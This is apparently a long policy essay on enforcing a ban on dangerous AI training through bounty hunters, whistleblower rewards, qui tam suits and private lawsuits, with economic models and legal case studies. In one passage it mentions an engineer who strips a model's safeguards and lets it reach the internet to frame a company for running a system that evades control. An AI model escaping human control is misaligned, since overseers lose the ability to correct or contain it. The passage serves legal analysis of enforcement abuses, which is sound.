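In his numerical example, restated in dollars, each potential offender has $100 million, and their gains from offending are spread evenly between nothing and $100 million. The fine is $100 million, the most they can pay. A system able to catch every offender costs $25 million per potential offender, and one able to catch half of them costs half as much. The enforcer has to spend this money even if nobody offends.

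If the chance of capture is p, the expected fine is $100 million × p, and a share 1 − p of potential offenders still find the offence worthwhile. Hunters break even when

100 × p × (1 − p) = 25 × p,

which means p = 0.75. They deter three quarters of potential offenders, and the harm makes no difference to this figure because hunters do not pay for it. If each offence does $80 million of harm, the best chance of capture is 55%, so hunters do too much. At $100 million they happen to get it right. From $125 million upwards the state should deter everyone, but hunters still stop at 75% because further effort would lose money.

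Landes and Posner accepted the point. According to Polinsky, they found that their model already allowed for under-enforcement, and they restricted their theorem to cases where the offender's wealth does not limit the fine. The most dangerous AI work does not meet that condition, because no developer could pay for the harm such work might do.

Bounty hunters who look for illegal training runs would also have high fixed costs, because they would have to pay staff who understand chips, data centres and model evaluation even in years when no developer broke the law. If a ban worked well, many hunters would go out of business, and developers would notice that fewer were watching.

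Polinsky showed that setting the bounty at a different amount from the fine can solve this problem if many hunters compete, but this can become very expensive. In his example, a legislature that wants to deter 90% of potential offenders has to pay $250 million per conviction. To deter 95%, it has to pay $500 million, five times what it collects from the offender.

In the same example, a lone bounty hunter would never choose to catch more than half of offenders, however large the bounty, because deterring the rest would shrink its supply of cases. Few firms have the skills to investigate frontier AI, so there could well be only one serious hunter. Polinsky concluded that when the harm is large enough, public enforcement is better even if it costs much more, provided, for example, that few offenders are impossible to deter.

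### What hunter and offender can gain by staying silent

If there is too much hunting, the legislature can pay a bounty smaller than the fine. In the first example, hunters keep entering until x + 2 equals the bounty, where x is their spending and both are in millions of dollars. With the fine still at $10 million, a bounty of $2.22 million brings spending back to $0.22 million and the chance of capture back to 10%. The state keeps the other $7.78 million of each fine.

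But the hunter and the offender can share the same $7.78 million if the hunter stays silent. Any payment between $2.22 million and $10 million leaves both better off than a conviction would. Extinction Bounties gives an AI example, in which a hunter finds a lab secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, so the lab offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. The hunter makes $5 million more than the bounty, the lab saves $35 million, and the training continues.

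In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson gives several reasons why blackmail deals between hunters and offenders' insurers are harder than they look. The insurer cannot be sure that another hunter won't get the same evidence, perhaps by buying it from the hunter it has just paid. The supposed blackmailer may lack the evidence and be recording the conversation to get it. And because a blackmailer can always demand more money later, the insurer has to spread its payments over time. Hanson expects these deals to pay hunters, on average, much less than the full fine.

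How well these obstacles work depends on how many people have the evidence. Garoupa and Klerman modelled two extremes. When many hunters know about an offence, bribing one of them is pointless because another can still prosecute. When only one hunter knows, that hunter and the offender always gain from a bribe. In their model the bribe equals the bounty, so the offender no longer faces the full fine. The lab in the AI example would face a penalty of $10 million instead of $50 million, or $15 million if it paid the bribe it offered.

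A secret training run could be easy or expensive to cover up with bribes, depending on how many employees have proof of it. If only one does, the company can easily disguise a bribe as a promotion or a retention bonus. If five do and each wants at least the $10 million bounty, their silence costs at least as much as the fine. A developer that limits what its staff know therefore also lowers the total cost of bribing those who could report it.

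Hanson's remedy is to ban deals between hunters and insurers, along with most other contact between them, when the fine is much larger than the bounty, for example more than three times as large (F > 3B). The fine is 4.5 times the bounty in the worked example and five times in the lab's case, so both would need the ban. He thinks the ban would be easier to enforce against competing hunters than against police officers who protect one another, but perhaps still not easy.

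He would tolerate blackmail by amateurs who come across evidence in their ordinary lives, since they spend little on hunting and so add little to the cost of a crime. That is reasonable if the main worry is wasted effort, but less so for AI, because employees who come across evidence at work are the people most likely to expose a secret training run, and every one who takes a bribe weakens the law.

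The ban also makes prevention harder. A hunter who learns that someone is about to commit a crime could sell a warning to that person's insurer, which would want to stop it. If the law forbids contact, the hunter gains more by waiting for the crime and collecting the bounty. Waiting is still tempting even though a rival might claim the bounty first. Hanson accepts this loss because he expects insurers to watch their clients closely. But AI developers can hardly buy such insurance now, and if the harm is irreversible, stopping a run before it starts is worth more than any fine. A law could instead pay the full bounty for proof of serious preparations, so that hunters would gain nothing by waiting.

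In Garoupa and Klerman's model, when one hunter holds all the evidence, a government that wanted the best overall result would abandon the smaller bounty and pay hunters the highest fine that offenders can afford. This would end bribery, but it would also cause the excessive hunting predicted by Landes and Posner's theorem.

### Manufactured cases

A bounty larger than the fine creates a different danger, which Garoupa and Klerman call collusion. If the state collects $100 million from an offender and pays the hunter $500 million, the hunter can pay someone to break the law, cover the fine and still profit. The easiest way to prevent this is never to pay a bounty above the fine, but that rules out the very large bounties that hunters would need to deter almost everyone.

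Keeping the bounty below the fine prevents collusion, but hunters can also frame people who never agreed to collude. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes how this happened in England. From 1692 the state paid £40, about what an artisan family spent in a year, to those who secured a conviction for highway robbery, which carried the death penalty. For most of the years from 1720 to 1752, it paid another £100 for robberies in and around London.

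The rewards attracted thief-takers, who already returned stolen goods to their owners for a fee. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, was responsible for prosecuting as many as 150 thieves between 1714 and 1724. Wild, and later a gang led by Stephen McDaniel, also staged crimes and got innocent men convicted. The gang's methods became a public scandal in 1754.

The rewards also did what Parliament wanted. London's main criminal court tried over two-thirds more defendants for highway robbery in periods when the £100 reward was available, although the government tended to offer it when robbery seemed to be increasing. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8% of those accused of highway robbery guilty of the full offence, compared with 32.6% for all offences. Clayton and Shoemaker think victims and witnesses pushed harder for a full conviction when money depended on it. A witness who exaggerates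 a real theft for a reward is harder to catch than a gang that invents a theft.

Clayton and Shoemaker argue that historians have paid too much attention to corruption. In surviving records from 1728 to 1733, 91.5% of the people who shared in a reward did so in only one of 28 court sessions, so few of them can have made a living from rewards. Apart from the famous scandals, they found little evidence of widespread corruption. Courts also caught some false accusations. John Waller repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery in the early 1730s, but several juries acquitted, and judges who had doubts got all but one of the resulting death sentences reprieved. Still, a successful framing looks like an ordinary conviction in the records, so nobody knows how common it was.

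Landes and Posner expected framing to be rare because it usually takes more effort to prove a false claim than a true one. They added that salaried police fabricate evidence too. Their argument is reassuring for large training runs, because the chips, electricity use and months of records would be hard to fake, but less so for offences that one employee can commit alone. For example, an engineer could remove a model's safeguards, let the model reach the internet, and then report the company for running a system that evades control.

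A legislature could refuse to pay anyone who took part in the offence, but many of the best witnesses to a secret training run will have worked on it. English judges chose to pay offenders who gave evidence. In 1730 John Wills received £30 for testifying against a fellow robber, and he escaped prosecution.

### When the forbidden act could be catastrophic

Hunters in the worked example waste money because they spend $8 million on an offence that does $1 million of harm. If the expected harm were $1 billion, few people would object to spending $8 million. Catching 80% of offenders would also be better than catching 10%, since a fine capped at $10 million is far too small at either rate. So if the offence could be catastrophic, overspending on catching real offenders is a minor problem compared with under-enforcement.

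Over-enforcement still matters for people whose lawful work resembles what the law forbids. Landes and Posner considered what happens if a fixed share of prosecutions convict an innocent person. More hunting then usually means more wrongful convictions. They thought lower fines under private enforcement might make up for this, but a law against catastrophic AI work would probably combine very high fines with intense hunting.

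Suppose a lab studies how models escape human control, so that developers can prevent it. The project is worth $500,000 a year to the lab, and a court would wrongly convict the lab in one case out of ten. If the lab has a 10% chance each year of facing a case, and the fine is $10 million, its expected annual loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 million = $100,000, and it continues. If the chance of a case rises to 80%, the expected loss is $800,000 and the lab stops. If the fine is $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million even with a 10% chance of a case, so the lab stops.

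Stopping a dangerous training run may be worth billions because of the catastrophe it could prevent. That does not justify stopping a harmless project, which prevents nothing and loses results that might have made later models safer.

Under Becker and Stigler's rule, an enforcer who loses pays the defendant's costs. This would help a lab that wins in court, as long as the bounty hunter has the money, but not a lab whose harmless work falls within the wording of the ban. The bounty hunter would win that case and, unlike a public prosecutor, would have no reason to drop it.

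## Rewards for insiders who report violations

Hanson's bounty hunters control their cases from start to finish. Two large American programmes also pay people for exposing violations, but they leave the government more control. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, takes information from whistleblowers, brings the cases itself and pays them a share of the penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government, the whistleblower files a lawsuit in the government's name, known as a qui tam suit, and the government then decides whether to take it over.

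### The agency keeps the case

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out who qualifies for an award. A whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information must arrive before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject, and it must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, shared if several people qualify.

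When the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless the whistleblower took part in the violation, waited too long to report it or obstructed the company's internal reporting. For larger awards it considers, among other things, how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped the investigators.

These rules ease two problems with bounty hunters. The first is that a hunter who learns of a planned crime may wait for it to happen before reporting it. The SEC pays less for late reports, and it cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025. The second is that people who took part in an offence are often the best witnesses to it. The SEC can still pay them a reduced award, as it did four times that year.

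Agency control also helps people who have broken the law only technically, since a whistleblower cannot force the SEC to bring a case. But the SEC is equally free to ignore a good tip. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* shows enforcement falling for three years in a row, while tips rose and then levelled off:

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Tips (approx.) | Awards (approx.) |
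|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 784 | 18,000 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 583 | 25,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 456 | 27,000 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 26,000 | $158 million |

The SEC's leaders say they now concentrate on serious violations and judge the programme by the quality of its cases. Whistleblowers have no control over that policy. An AI engineer who reported a violation could lose their career and then find that a new head of the agency had other priorities.

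### The whistleblower files the suit

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes a penalty for each violation plus three times the damages. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, a federal appeals court opinion, Branch (2026) explains how a private suit proceeds. The whistleblower, legally called a relator, files the complaint under seal, so only the court and the government know about it for at least 60 days while the government investigates and decides whether to join.

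If the government joins a False Claims Act suit, it takes charge of the case; if it declines, the relator can carry on alone. The government can join later if it shows good cause. Once it has joined, it can have the suit dismissed over the relator's objection, and the Supreme Court has told judges to allow this in all but the most exceptional cases. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) gives the relator's share as 15% to 25% of the proceeds when the government joins and 25% to 30% when it does not.

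While one suit is pending, nobody except the government can bring another based on the same facts. This "first-to-file" rule discourages the crowding that Landes and Posner worried about, because a second relator earns nothing for duplicating the first one's work. It also rewards people for filing quickly, perhaps before they have good evidence. But Branch notes that if a court dismisses the first suit on procedural grounds, someone else can sue over the same facts, so a weak first suit does not protect the defendant forever.

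The Justice Department counted a record 1,297 new qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, and more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from these and earlier suits. According to Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025*, $3.0 billion came from cases the government had joined and $2.3 billion from cases it had declined to join.

Most of the second figure comes from one verdict, so it may overstate how well private parties do with cases the government passes over. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Janssen has appealed, and the government has not collected any of the money. Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* describes the judgment as the largest ever in a case the government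 declined to join. Without it, the declined cases produced about $0.7 billion, less than a quarter as much as the cases the government joined.

A recent case shows how the government uses its power to dismiss qui tam suits. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company running three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. She soon told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and after about two weeks she took her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day. The government at first declined to join her qui tam suit but later joined to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026, and Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group,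 L.L.C.* that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

### The constitutional attack on qui tam

Qui tam relators do work that government lawyers normally do, and defendants argue that the US Constitution forbids this. In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first judge to agree. The case began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and several other companies. She alleged that they had given false diagnosis codes to Medicare, a federal health insurance programme, to obtain higher payments.

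Mizelle dismissed the case. She reasoned that a relator holds a continuing office with significant government power. The Constitution requires the president, or someone else with the authority, to appoint such officers, but Zafirov had in effect appointed herself.

The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, overturned her ruling on 1 September 2026. Branch, writing for the court, held that relators have no continuing office. A relator's role ends with the case, the pay is a single share of the proceeds, and no other private person can take over the role. Every appeals court to consider the opposing argument has now rejected it, according to Chenery (2026) in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered*.

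The Eleventh Circuit sent the defendants' two remaining arguments back to the district court. They argue that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the president alone, and that the president cannot ensure the laws are faithfully carried out without enough control over relators. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* reports that appeals raising constitutional objections are also pending in two other circuits, including one over the $1.6 billion verdict. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about qui tam, and it takes four votes to hear a case.

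The government's power to dismiss suits is probably the best answer to the claim that the president lacks control. But it defeats one of Hanson's main purposes, stopping officials from quietly exempting anyone. If Congress banned dangerous AI training and let private parties enforce the ban through qui tam suits, an administration that opposed the ban could have nearly all of those suits dismissed. The SEC's model avoids the constitutional dispute because public officials bring the cases, but it gives those officials even more discretion.

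### Do rewards expose more violations?

The most direct evidence on the effect of rewards comes from experiments. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a 2023 literature review which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens their moral reasons for reporting. The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, also concluded in 2024 that rewards encourage whistleblowing, according to Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site. Experiments can isolate the effect of a payment, but their participants do not usually risk their careers.

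Totals from real programmes are harder to interpret. Beri and Baker credit the SEC programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The SEC would have collected some of that money anyway, because it also pays people who help with investigations it has already begun. Nobody can observe how many of the other cases it would have found without offering a reward.

Most tips earn no reward. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips and granted awards to 48 people, or roughly one for every 560 tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, and excluding theirs, the ratio is about one in 310. The SEC's annual report does not give the number of tips that proved useful. Neither ratio measures it, because awards often relate to tips from earlier years and a useful tip earns nothing if the sanctions total $1 million or less. Of the people who claimed an award, the SEC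 paid 48 and turned down 275.

Sorting tips takes a lot of work. Beri and Baker cite critics who say that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees for the job, which means 540 to 900 tips each at the 2025 volume. Whistleblowers' lawyers say that AI is causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually lead to strong cases (Jarvis 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

False tips do little damage to deterrence as long as the agency rejects them. Write p for a guilty company's chance of having to pay the fine F, and q for an innocent company's chance. Obeying the law now costs q × F in expected fines, so a company that would gain G from breaking it obeys only if

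(p − q) × F > G.

In the earlier example, a training run worth $300 million and a 30% chance of punishment required a fine of more than $1 billion. If innocent companies also face a 10% chance of punishment, breaking the law raises a company's chance by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $300 million ÷ 0.2, or $1.5 billion. An agency that accepts weak evidence to catch more offenders may raise both chances by the same amount. The difference between them then stays the same, so the extra convictions add nothing to deterrence.

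### Thirty whistleblowers

To help design a whistleblower office for AI, Beri and Baker studied 30 people who had exposed wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the names at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each case they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts. When they could not establish a fact for every case, they gave a range, such as retaliation in 57% to 67% of cases.

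At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of these insiders were executives or mid-level employees. Half first complained inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. Four received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who had reported a nuclear services company.

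At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have moral motives, and only 27% seemed to have financial ones. Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who may have acted purely for money. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample is small and consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It leaves out everyone who decided to keep quiet, the people a reward would have to persuade.

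The cases also suggest that whistleblowers may be too slow for AI. The wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, and most whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it. That may be soon enough to end a long-running fraud, but a forbidden training run could finish in 90 days.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction, probably more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because people at leading developers have so much to lose. They mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The reward should stay below the sanction to rule out collusion, and the sanction should exceed the company's expected gain from breaking the law.

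To build trust, Beri and Baker also recommend that the office accept anonymous tips, secure its computers and have enough staff to follow them up. It should advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, advertise itself within the industry and seek public endorsements. The law should forbid retaliation, and whistleblowers threatened with violence should get witness protection. They also suggest special visas for informants abroad.

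They warn against introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once, because companies might then resist other kinds of oversight. A developer could refuse to let auditors in, for example, because any of them might collect a very large reward for reporting it. Auditors already have reasons to report what they find, so the law could exclude them from the largest rewards. More broadly, they advise starting with a few laws and extending the programme gradually. This is a political judgment that the 30 cases do not test, and a legislature that feared a catastrophe soon might reasonably reject it.

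### What AI laws offer whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Contracts that prevent such reports are also illegal. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Engineers without safety duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law but not every danger.

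The EU protects more people. Its AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and the directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to a public authority without complaining to the company first. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive does not require governments to pay rewards.

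In May 2025 US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, it protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, but the bill offered no reward for a tip.

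In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips in breach of American export controls. Informants would receive a share of the fines. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

Smuggling suits the SEC's model well because every offence involves a sale. US export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so smuggling $100 million of chips could cost the offender $200 million. A 10% share would bring the informant $20 million if the government collected the fine, which may be difficult when the smugglers are abroad.

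### When nobody has stolen any money

If a developer takes a forbidden risk but harms nobody, the government has no loss to recover, and the informant's reward depends entirely on the penalty set by law, which can be small. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share would be only $300,000. Under the SEC's rules, a single violation would earn the informant nothing, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million.

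Suppose an engineer expects to lose $5 million in future earnings by reporting an employer and sees a 20% chance of receiving an award. The award would have to be $25 million to cover the expected loss, so if awards are 30% of the sanction, the sanction would have to be at least $83 million. Some people would report for less, for moral reasons. The Senate bill of September 2025 would set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. At that minimum, a 30% award would be $27 million after 90 days but only $3 million after ten, so the engineer would gain by letting the dangerous work continue. Reducing awards for delay, as the SEC does, would help only if the agency could show when the engineer found out.

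When an early tip lets an agency stop a training run before it breaks the law, the public gets the best outcome, but the informant might get nothing because there may be no fine. Similarly, in September 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower whose information had greatly advanced an investigation, but it paid no award because it had not collected any money. An AI law could avoid this by offering fixed rewards based on the seriousness of the danger. The SEC pays its awards from a fund of money collected from past offenders, which held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. A new AI office would have no past fines to draw on, so the legislature would have to provide the money.

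The False Claims Act could apply to a developer that lied about safety to win a government contract. Damages would depend on what the government had paid under the contract, however dangerous the model was. The act would not normally cover a model that the developer trained with private money and kept for its own use. Jackson's case shows how hard it is to turn a safety complaint into a fraud claim. She had to argue that the government would not have authorised the vaccine had it known about the problems with the trial, but the government itself called her claims misinformation. Her separate retaliation claim also failed, because the act protects only efforts to stop fraud on the government. The trial court found that she had not adequately alleged such efforts or shown that Ventavia knew of them.

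Evidence of a dangerous training run will usually include trade secrets. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had used millions of Facebook profiles. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who report a suspected violation of law by disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer. An employee who reports dangerous conduct that no law forbids does not get that protection, which is a reason to write AI safety duties into law even if the penalties are small.

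Security secrets are harder to handle because some AI work is for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and even a private developer's files could help a thief copy a dangerous model. An informant should therefore bring records of computing use, test results and internal messages, but not the model itself. The office would need staff with security clearances and a secure way to receive the files. Two of the four anonymous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, leaked government secrets to outside publishers, and both lost their anonymity. A secure official channel would give people in their position an alternative to the press, unless they suspected the government itself of breaking the law.

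## Lawsuits by private parties, their abuses and the safeguards

Someone who has never worked for a company can still sue it for breaking the law if a statute gives them a private right of action. No agency has to bring the case. Some of these statutes allow only injured people to sue, while others allow anyone.

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, so few people would sue over a $1,000 loss. Legislatures can change this by making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees. They can also set a fixed sum for each violation, so that plaintiffs do not have to prove what they lost. Lawyers can then combine thousands of small claims into one class action and take a share of the total. Four state laws show how differently these choices can turn out:

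| Law | Who may sue | Amount | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Proposition 65 (1986) | Anyone acting in the public interest | Up to $2,500 per violation per day | 75% state, 25% plaintiff |
| California's Private Attorneys General Act (2004) | Employees, also on behalf of colleagues | Usually $100 per employee per pay period | 65% state, 35% employees |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | People whose data a company took | $1,000, or $5,000 if reckless or deliberate | Plaintiffs |
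| Texas's Senate Bill 8 (2021) | Anyone except officials | At least $10,000 per abortion | Plaintiff |

Under all four, a defendant who loses can also expect to pay the plaintiff's lawyers.

### Warning labels in California

According to the California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), Californians voted for Proposition 65 because they believed that "state government agencies have failed to provide them with adequate protection" from toxic chemicals. The law requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 listed chemicals.

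About 40 private enforcers sent a record 5,398 notices of violation in 2024, according to *Prop 65 Year-End Highlights* by Roybal, McPherson and colleagues. One enforcer sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica, and five of the restaurants had settled by paying $500.

Most of the money from private Proposition 65 settlements goes to lawyers. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* lists 829 private settlements worth $35.2 million, of which $27.3 million (77.5%) was legal fees and costs and 17.1% was civil penalties. The plaintiffs' bounty, a quarter of those penalties, came to about $1.5 million, so cutting it would hardly discourage these suits.

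Clients of one law firm reached 147 of the 829 settlements, averaging just under $20,000 each. An innocent business may well pay that much to avoid a trial. A consumer group sued a rice company in 2014, and the company did not win until 2024, after which the group appealed. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), from the state's main business lobby, reports a 2024 total of more than 1,300 settlements and $101 million.

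Enforcement of the law has also reduced lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewellery and many other products, according to a statement by Attorney General Rob Bonta in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). He does not separate the effect of private suits from that of the state's own cases.

California has tried several corrections. Since 2001 a plaintiff who alleges a missing warning has had to file a certificate of merit stating that an expert has reviewed the evidence and that the case is reasonable. A 2013 amendment let businesses avoid a suit by fixing certain missing warnings within 14 days. Since 2017 the attorney general has had to write to both sides when he believes a case has no merit. The number of notices still reached a record in 2024. The certificate can stop groundless accusations, but it doesn't stop suits over trivial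 violations that are real, as a missing sign in a restaurant may be.

The latest correction, in September 2026, concerns settlements. Courts already had to approve them once a plaintiff had filed suit, but one court approved a settlement over the objection of the attorney general, who said it let people's exposure to mercury rise without any warning. Under the amended law, which CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026) reproduces, a judge must also find that a settlement benefits the public. The judge can now reduce the legal fees and approve the rest of the settlement. In an earlier case against Walmart, a court had to reject an entire settlement because of $200,000 in fees. The plaintiff's lawyers had sent more than 300 similar notices since 2020 and collected at least $7 million.

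### Payslips and fingerprints

California extended private enforcement to workplaces in 2004, after legislators found that the state's labour agencies did not have enough staff to keep up with a growing workforce. Under the Private Attorneys General Act, an employee can sue for the civil penalties that the state could have collected. At $100 per employee per pay period, a payslip error at a company with 1,000 employees and 26 pay periods a year could cost

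1,000 × 26 × $100 = $2.6 million a year.

Employees who had suffered one kind of violation could also sue over others that affected only their colleagues. Business groups collected enough signatures to put a replacement for the act on the November 2024 ballot, but withdrew it in June 2024 when legislators agreed to a reform. Employees can now normally sue only over violations they suffered themselves. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice generally pays at most 15% of the penalty, and one that does so within 60 days after the notice pays at most 30%. In the example, the maximum falls to $390,000 or $780,000 respectively. Employers therefore gain by checking their payrolls before anyone complains, although a court may have to decide which steps were reasonable.

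Illinois had trouble with how its biometric privacy law defined a violation. The law requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after, according to Goldberg and Hansen (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

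In 2023 the same court ruled, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, that every scan of an employee's fingerprint without proper consent was a separate violation. For 9,500 employees, the potential damages came to $17 billion, or nearly $1.8 million each. The court noted that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify the law. An amendment in August 2024 limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. At $1,000 each, 9,500 employees could claim $9.5 million.

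Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study by an industry group which found that plaintiffs in these cases received an average of $506 and their lawyers $11.5 million. This comparison is misleading because the $506 went to one person, while the lawyers earned their fees by representing thousands. If 50,000 people each received $506, they would get $25.3 million in total, more than twice the lawyers' fee. Plaintiffs have also used the Illinois law against an AI company, Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of online images. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that the suit, which also relied on other states' privacy laws, ended in a $50 million settlement.

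### A law designed to avoid the courts

Texas chose private enforcement for a different reason, which was to make its 2021 abortion ban harder for judges to block. Senate Bill 8 banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, although the Supreme Court still recognised a constitutional right to abortion. Judges usually block an unconstitutional law by ordering officials not to enforce it, so Texas forbade its officials to enforce the ban and let anyone else sue people who performed or assisted a forbidden abortion.

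The procedure favoured plaintiffs. Plaintiffs who won could recover their legal fees, but defendants who won could not. Plaintiffs living in Texas could sue in their home county. A defendant who defeated one plaintiff could not use that victory as a defence against the next.

Clinics asked the federal courts to block SB 8 before anyone sued them. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court let them proceed only against a few medical licensing officials. The Texas Supreme Court then ruled that those officials could not enforce the law either, which ended the challenge. Hardly anyone ever sued under SB 8, but the threat of unlimited suits made most clinics comply, and abortions in Texas fell by about half in the law's first month.

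A legislature could use the same design to keep judges from reviewing a disputed AI ban. A developer that thought the ban unconstitutional could challenge it only by breaking it, waiting for someone to sue and then defending itself, perhaps many times. Most developers would probably stop the work instead, including lawful research close to what the ban prohibits.

The remedy is to let a public official enforce the law too, so that a developer can sue the official. The California Chamber of Commerce sued the state's attorney general over required warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods. LexBlog reports that a federal court found the warning requirement unconstitutional and barred the attorney general and all private enforcers from enforcing it. The attorney general appealed in June 2025.

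### What each safeguard costs

Giving companies notice and time to fix a violation protects those that made an honest mistake, and it works well for violations such as a missing document. But a company that can always fix a violation without paying a penalty has little reason to comply before somebody complains. Notice also works badly for a ban on training. If a bounty hunter has to wait 60 days before suing over a 90-day training run, two thirds of the run may be over by then, and the developer will have had two months to hide the evidence. An AI law could keep the notice period for disclosure duties but let plaintiffs ask immediately for an injunction (a court order to stop) against banned training.

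If the government can dismiss private suits, as in qui tam cases, officials can stop harmful ones but also protect a favoured company. As a compromise, California's Proposition 65 blocks a private suit only if a public prosecutor has already sued over the violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, so officials who want to keep private parties out have to enforce the law themselves.

Making the loser pay both sides' legal fees discourages weak cases, but it can discourage strong ones too. Write B for the bounty, w for the plaintiff's chance of winning, C for the plaintiff's legal costs and D for the defendant's. If only a losing defendant pays the other side's fees, as in Texas, suing is worthwhile when

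w × B > (1 − w) × C.

If the loser always pays, the condition becomes

w × B > (1 − w) × (C + D).

Suppose the bounty is $10,000, the plaintiff spends $20,000 and the defendant spends $100,000. Under the Texas rule, the plaintiff needs a 67% chance of winning to break even. If the loser always pays, the plaintiff needs a 92% chance, and the defendant can raise that figure by hiring more expensive lawyers, as frontier developers easily can. A legislature could cap the amount a losing plaintiff owes, or make losing plaintiffs pay only when they had no reasonable basis for suing.

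Penalties for false claims target dishonest plaintiffs more directly. Under Proposition 65, a judge who finds that there was no exposure to a listed chemical can privately examine the evidence behind the certificate of merit. If the certificate had no credible factual basis, the suit counts as frivolous and the court can impose sanctions. But most of the pressure on innocent businesses comes from settlements, which end the case before a judge looks at the evidence. Harsh penalties could also deter honest outsiders, who will rarely have complete proof of what happened inside an AI lab.

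Caps on penalties prevent a repeat of the $17 billion White Castle faced, but a low cap makes the offence affordable. At Proposition 65's maximum of $2,500 a day, a single violation lasting 90 days would cost $225,000, which would hardly deter the company that expected to gain $300 million from a forbidden training run.

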